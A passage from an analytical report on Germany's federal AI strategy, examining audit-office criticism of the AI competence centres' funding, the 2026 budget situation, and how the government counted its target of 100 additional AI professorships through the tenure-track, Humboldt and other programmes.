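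The ministry had to examine whether the funding model was economical, but the court found that it did so only after the federal government and the states had concluded their agreement, when the result could hardly change the decision. The ministry also left out some possible alternatives. The court doubted that the model was the cheapest available, or flexible enough to let a centre take in new partners.

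The centres have no legal personality. A coordinating university receives the money and passes part of it on as project funding to other universities and institutes, so different rules apply to different parts of the same centre, and it is not always clear who is responsible for what. The states employ the staff but do not list the centres' posts separately in their budgets. As a result, the court found, nobody has a full overview of who works at a centre and what they earn, including the new AI professors. The court told the ministry to insist that the states identify the posts it funds.

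The host states must provide half of the centres' funding, but not all of it in money. They may count contributions in kind, such as staff salaries, and the Bundesrechnungshof found it partly unclear whether these contributions were additional. If a state counts a professor it was already paying, it formally meets its obligation without giving the centre anything new. The centres' real budget could then be well below twice the federal contribution.

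The research ministry rejected most of the criticisms in the court's report. But the report covers the ministry's entire budget, and the court did not record a separate reply on the centres, so it is unclear which of these findings the ministry disputes. The court's objections are about administration and do not contradict the international board, which had judged the centres' scientific plans. Some of the objections arise because the states are responsible for universities, which prevents the federal government from employing the centres' staff itself. But the federal government could have compared the alternatives before signing, and it can still ask the states for a proper list of posts.

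### The position in 2026

The strategy's spending period ended in 2025, and most new federal money for AI now comes through the Hightech Agenda. The research ministry told the Bundesrechnungshof, the federal audit office, that it would finance the agenda with €5.5 billion from a special fund for infrastructure and climate neutrality and €4.5 billion from a climate fund, both by the end of the current parliament, plus €2 billion a year from its regular budget. AI is one of six key technologies that share this money. The auditors objected that it was hard to tell from the budget how much the agenda would receive in total. In the draft budget for 2026, the government cut the special fund's line for research in key technologies from €398 million to €330 million, with AI among the fields affected, but raised the line for infrastructure from €72 million to €368 million.

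The government has also reclassified its main budget line for AI research, which once paid for the competence centres, as spending on the protection of IT systems. Such spending can be partly exempt from Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing. The auditors questioned the change because the programmes were designed to strengthen the economy, while parliament had created the exemption with defence in mind.

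Measuring AI funding has again proved difficult. In December 2025 the Greens asked what share of the Hightech Agenda's money was for AI in science. The Bundesregierung (2025) replied that it could not clearly separate projects that use AI for scientific purposes from others, and gave no figure.

Industry's complaint has shifted from the size of the funding to how long it will last. In *Der Bundeshaushalt 2027 aus Sicht der digitalen Wirtschaft* (August 2026), the association Bitkom criticised the government for financing central digital projects from the special fund over the long term, with no prospect so far of moving them permanently into the regular budget. The five university centres are better protected, since their €50 million is already in the regular budget. But they are outside the pact that gives Germany's large research organisations 3% more each year, so if the sum stays the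 same, it will gradually pay for fewer researchers as salaries rise.

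## The 100 additional AI professorships

The government reached its target of 100 additional AI professorships in 2022, according to the OECD, three years before the strategy's spending period ended. The size of this achievement depends on what counts as "additional" and what counts as "AI", and the strategy gave no starting number to count from.

A professorship can be additional in three senses. A university may have filled it after November 2018, it may exist only because of the strategy, or it may raise the total number of AI professors in Germany. A post that a university had planned for years and then filled with an AI professor from another German university is additional only in the first sense.

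Bitkom is a more likely source of the idea of extra professorships than acatech, whose forum had not asked for any. By May 2018, Bitkom had been calling for at least 40 more AI chairs for some time, as members of parliament noted in a question to the federal government. When the strategy promised 100, Bitkom welcomed them as "a strong signal". It is unclear how the number rose from 40 to 100.

### How many AI professors there were to begin with

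The research ministry commissioned a count of AI professorships from VDI/VDE Innovation + Technik, a Berlin firm. In February 2019, Mah and Büching searched the website of every German higher education institution for the phrase "Künstliche Intelligenz" and looked through press releases and job advertisements. They found 192 professorships with a focus on AI and another 22 in planning (Mah and Büching 2019, *Künstliche Intelligenz in Studium und Lehre*).

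Other counts from the period differ. The ministry cited at least 142 chairs, but only in computer science. To show how ambitious the target was, the Christian Democrats' parliamentary group, CDU/CSU (2019), cited an estimate by the research centre DFKI of 126 professorships at universities and 29 at universities of applied sciences. Huber, Huth and Alsabah (2020) checked the websites of computer science chairs for Bitkom's *KI-Forschung in Deutschland* and found about 200 AI professorships at universities alone.

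The number of AI professorships depends heavily on how they are defined. Mah and Büching found 32 in Berlin, while the city's government put the number of professors doing research on AI at more than 100. The difference is about 70, or more than two thirds of the national target.

The Plattform Lernende Systeme offers Mah and Büching's study on its website, but the ministry commissioned and paid for it. The two researchers used the platform's map of AI projects as a starting point and found gaps in it. They suggested that the platform, or a new website, could become a central register of AI professorships and degree courses. Such a register would have helped the government check its target. Hosting the study is not evidence that the platform or acatech proposed or assessed the target.

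Kersting, Peters and Rothkopf (2019), in *Was ist eine Professur für Künstliche Intelligenz?*, objected that the strategy never explained what an AI professorship was. The three Darmstadt professors proposed a test based on how appointment committees work. Ideally, an AI professor publishes in journals and at conferences that cover the whole field, such as AAAI and IJCAI. Someone who publishes only in the specialist outlets of one branch, such as machine learning, holds a chair in that branch, and a committee should check how closely the research is connected to AI. This test would exclude most lawyers and philosophers who write about AI. The professors also warned against judging researchers by publication counts alone.

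The government preferred a wider definition. In November 2020 it told the Bundestag that it agreed with a Bitkom proposal to place AI professorships in other departments too, such as business and law. This fits the strategy's stated purpose of giving AI a broad base at universities, but it makes any comparison with the earlier numbers unreliable. Huber and colleagues also recommended such posts, but left existing law chairs out of their count. Including law chairs among the new posts but not in the starting number would overstate the growth.

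### The first 28 posts

In a February 2019 speech, the research ministry promised parliament, "We are setting up 100 new AI professorships at the universities" (Bundesregierung, 2019). Three months later the AfD asked how many of the posts had been filled and when the rest would follow. The government's reply, *Stand der Dinge bei der Schaffung von 100 zusätzlich neuen Professuren* (Bundesregierung, 2019), said that measures were being prepared but gave neither a number nor a date. The government had not decided what share of the AI budget would go to professorships.

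By then the government had chosen two ways to create the professorships, through Humboldt professorships for researchers from abroad and through new posts at the competence centres. The AfD also asked how many of the 100 would be tenure-track posts, which are fixed-term professorships that become permanent if the holder passes an evaluation. The government replied that Humboldt professorships were generally not tenure-track and that it had not yet decided on other measures.

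In September 2020, research minister Karliczek told the Bundestag's inquiry commission on AI that universities had filled 28 AI professorships since the strategy was adopted. In November, the federal government confirmed that 15 of them came from the 2016 tenure-track programme.

The AfD, citing the newspaper Tagesspiegel, objected that the ministry had "borrowed" these 15 posts from another scheme. It added that the other 13 had to do with AI only in the widest sense, but its one example, a chair in civil law, technology law and IT law at Berlin's Humboldt University, does not prove this of all 13. The party also thought that in May 2019 the government had ruled out tenure-track posts. The government answered that its earlier reply had concerned only the Humboldt professorships and any future measures. It was right about the wording, but in May it had not mentioned counting a programme that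 was already running, even though the AfD had asked directly about tenure-track posts.

The government's main defence was that it had funded AI for many years and that the strategy covered both existing and new measures, so leaving out successful older programmes would distort the picture. This fairly describes federal support for AI as a whole, but it is a weak argument for counting an older programme's results towards a target of *additional* posts. The count was also generous in including professorships that the states had set up "in the context of" the federal measures, not only those that the research ministry had funded.

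The government had already approved all 1,000 tenure-track posts and had no plans to add more for AI. An AI professor appointed through the programme therefore fills a post that, without the strategy, would have gone either to someone in another field or to an AI researcher anyway. The strategy could at most have encouraged universities to use more of the posts for AI.

The budget figures have the same weakness. When the AfD asked what money was available for the 100 professorships, the government listed three items in the 2020 budget: €4.0 million for the Humboldt professorships in AI, €55.8 million for the tenure-track programme, and the project funding for the competence centres. The largest sum, for the tenure-track programme, paid for posts in all subjects, so only a small part of it can have gone to AI.

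### From 28 posts to 150

In May 2022 the research ministry, by then led by Karliczek's successor, Bettina Stark-Watzinger, announced that a university had filled the 100th additional AI professorship. Universities had made 28 appointments in the first 22 months and 72 in the next 20. Part of this acceleration was to be expected, because at least a year usually passes between advertising a professorship and the new professor's first day.

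By 2023 the count had reached 150, which the OECD breaks down by programme:

| Route | Posts by 2023 | Relation to the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure-track programme | 85 | Agreed in 2016 and open to all subjects |
| Five university competence centres | 24 | Most centres are older, but the government expanded them under the strategy |
| Humboldt professorship for AI | 18 | New line of an existing award |
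| Joint appointments by universities and research institutes | 15 | Unclear |
| Programmes of the German Research Foundation (DFG), the main funder of university research | 8 | Unclear |

The government counts 150 professorships. There are 65 without the tenure-track posts, and 42 if only the Humboldt professorships and the posts at the centres are included. The tenure-track programme made up 54% of the first 28 posts and 57% of the 150, so the government did not rely on it any less as its newer measures got under way.

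The figure of 65 is probably the fairest starting point, since the joint appointments and the DFG posts may or may not owe something to the strategy. For the strategy to have produced 100 AI professorships that would not otherwise have existed, at least 35 of the 85 tenure-track posts must have gone to AI because of it. That is possible, as interest in AI was growing quickly, but that interest might have led universities to choose AI anyway. The government told the Bundestag in 2020 that it did not know how many AI professorships universities had filled in the five years before the strategy, so there is no earlier trend for comparison.

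The OECD's figures are not an independent check either. For its breakdown of the 150 posts, the OECD cites the ministry's announcement of the 100th, which came too early to be the source of the higher total, but the newer numbers presumably also came from the ministry. Repeating Mah and Büching's search with the same method would be a better test. If all 150 posts were a net gain, the search should find about 340 professorships, and more if Bavaria carried out its separate plan for another 100.

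### The audit of the tenure-track programme

In June 2025 the Bundesrechnungshof completed an audit of the tenure-track programme. The audit covered all subjects, not just the AI posts, but its findings are relevant to the target because the programme supplied more than half of the total.

The programme was meant to establish the tenure-track career path at universities that did not yet have it. The auditors found that the ministry had also funded universities that did, and called this uneconomical. The ministry replied that it had paid only for additional posts. Both can be right, since a university can add posts without changing how it recruits. The dispute over the AI professorships was similar, with the ministry counting new posts while its critics asked what the federal money had changed.

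Each funded post comes with a flat-rate "strategy supplement" for the university. Universities spent it mainly on administering the programme, according to the auditors, who saw no lasting effect from this. The ministry considered the administrative work strategically important.

The auditors also found that few tenure-track professorships had been created without federal money. This supports the government to some extent, because it suggests that many of the 85 AI posts would not have existed, at least in this form, without the programme. But the programme came from the 2016 agreement, not the AI strategy. The finding also suggests that few such posts may be created after the programme ends in 2032. The auditors opposed extending it or making it permanent, and wanted the states and universities to design and pay for new career paths themselves. The ministry did not rule out further federal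 funding.

### The Humboldt professorships

The Humboldt professorship for AI is the clearest case of bringing in additional professors, because it is only for researchers who work abroad. Each award is worth up to €5 million, so the 30 that the government planned could cost up to €150 million. A university has to nominate the candidate, and an independent committee meets twice a year to select the recipients.

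The first two rounds brought 21 nominations, seven of them for researchers in the United Kingdom, four in the United States and three in Switzerland. Only three of the nominees were women, about the same proportion as the 14.5% that Huber and colleagues found among existing AI professors in Germany.

One of the first two appointments was not additional. According to Huber and colleagues, a professor in Tübingen had already won a regular Humboldt professorship before the government published its strategy, and the award was then transferred to the new AI line. The government told the Bundestag that the committee had first chosen the professor under the regular programme and had formally confirmed the choice for the AI line in autumn 2019. Without this post, the narrowest count falls from 42 to 41.

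The government wanted to fill all 30 professorships by the end of October 2024. By 2023, after about four years, it had filled 18. At that rate, four or five a year, it would have missed the target by several posts. The competence centres were also counting on these awards. On its page *AI Professorships*, the centre in Dresden and Leipzig says it plans two Humboldt professorships and up to 12 other AI professorships as a contribution to the national target of 100.

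### Why the posts were hard to fill

In its 2019 report, the expert commission EFI questioned whether universities could fill the 100 professorships with good people. It recommended spreading the appointments over a longer period, setting up junior research groups and funding 1,000 international doctoral scholarships over five years.

Huber and colleagues explained why the posts would be hard to fill. Over the previous five years, the number of professors in Germany had grown by about 640 a year across all subjects. The federal and Bavarian plans together would have added 200 in AI alone, roughly doubling the number that Bitkom had found. Jan Peters, one of the three Darmstadt professors who had proposed the test, said that 15 existing AI professorships were vacant and hard to fill at the end of 2018. Searches often fail for lack of suitable candidates or drag on for years in negotiations.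 Large internet companies can offer higher pay, better equipment and often more freedom.

Huber and colleagues also predicted that many new posts would go to people who were already AI professors in Germany, because their experience and reputation give them an advantage over younger applicants. Each such move leaves a vacancy at another university, and the country gains nobody until someone from outside fills it. When the FDP asked how the government would prevent this, the government replied that the Humboldt professorships were for applicants from abroad and that its measures as a whole aimed to raise the total number of professors. The Humboldt requirement addresses the objection for 18 of the 150 posts. Tenure-track posts are probably less affected, since they are meant for early-career researchers.

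A new professorship also does not automatically bring more research. Huber and colleagues describe German professors as research managers who spend much of their time on teaching, administration and funding applications while their staff do most of the research. If the number of professors grows faster than the available grants, competition for funding increases. In the first round of the economics ministry's AI innovation competition, only about 12% of applicants succeeded.

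Bitkom's paper proposed several remedies, including part-time chairs for people who also work at a company and posts open only to women where state law allows. Bitkom represents companies that would benefit from part-time professors, but its account of the shortage agrees with EFI's.

### Whether the professors stayed

In 2020 the FDP asked the government how many AI researchers had left Germany, arrived from abroad or moved between German universities. The government had no figures. The party cited Antonio Krüger of DFKI and the economist Dietmar Harhoff, who had both found that more AI researchers were leaving the country than entering it.

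The OECD reports a more favourable result, based on LinkedIn data. Between 2019 and 2022, more LinkedIn members with AI skills moved to Germany than left it. Most of these people are not professors, however, and a country can attract software engineers while losing its leading researchers, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict.

In 2023, many of the tenure-track professors still had to pass the evaluation that would make their posts permanent. People consulted for the OECD's review praised the professorship initiative and wanted it to continue. According to the review, longer-term funding for the competence centres is crucial if universities are to appoint more AI professors.
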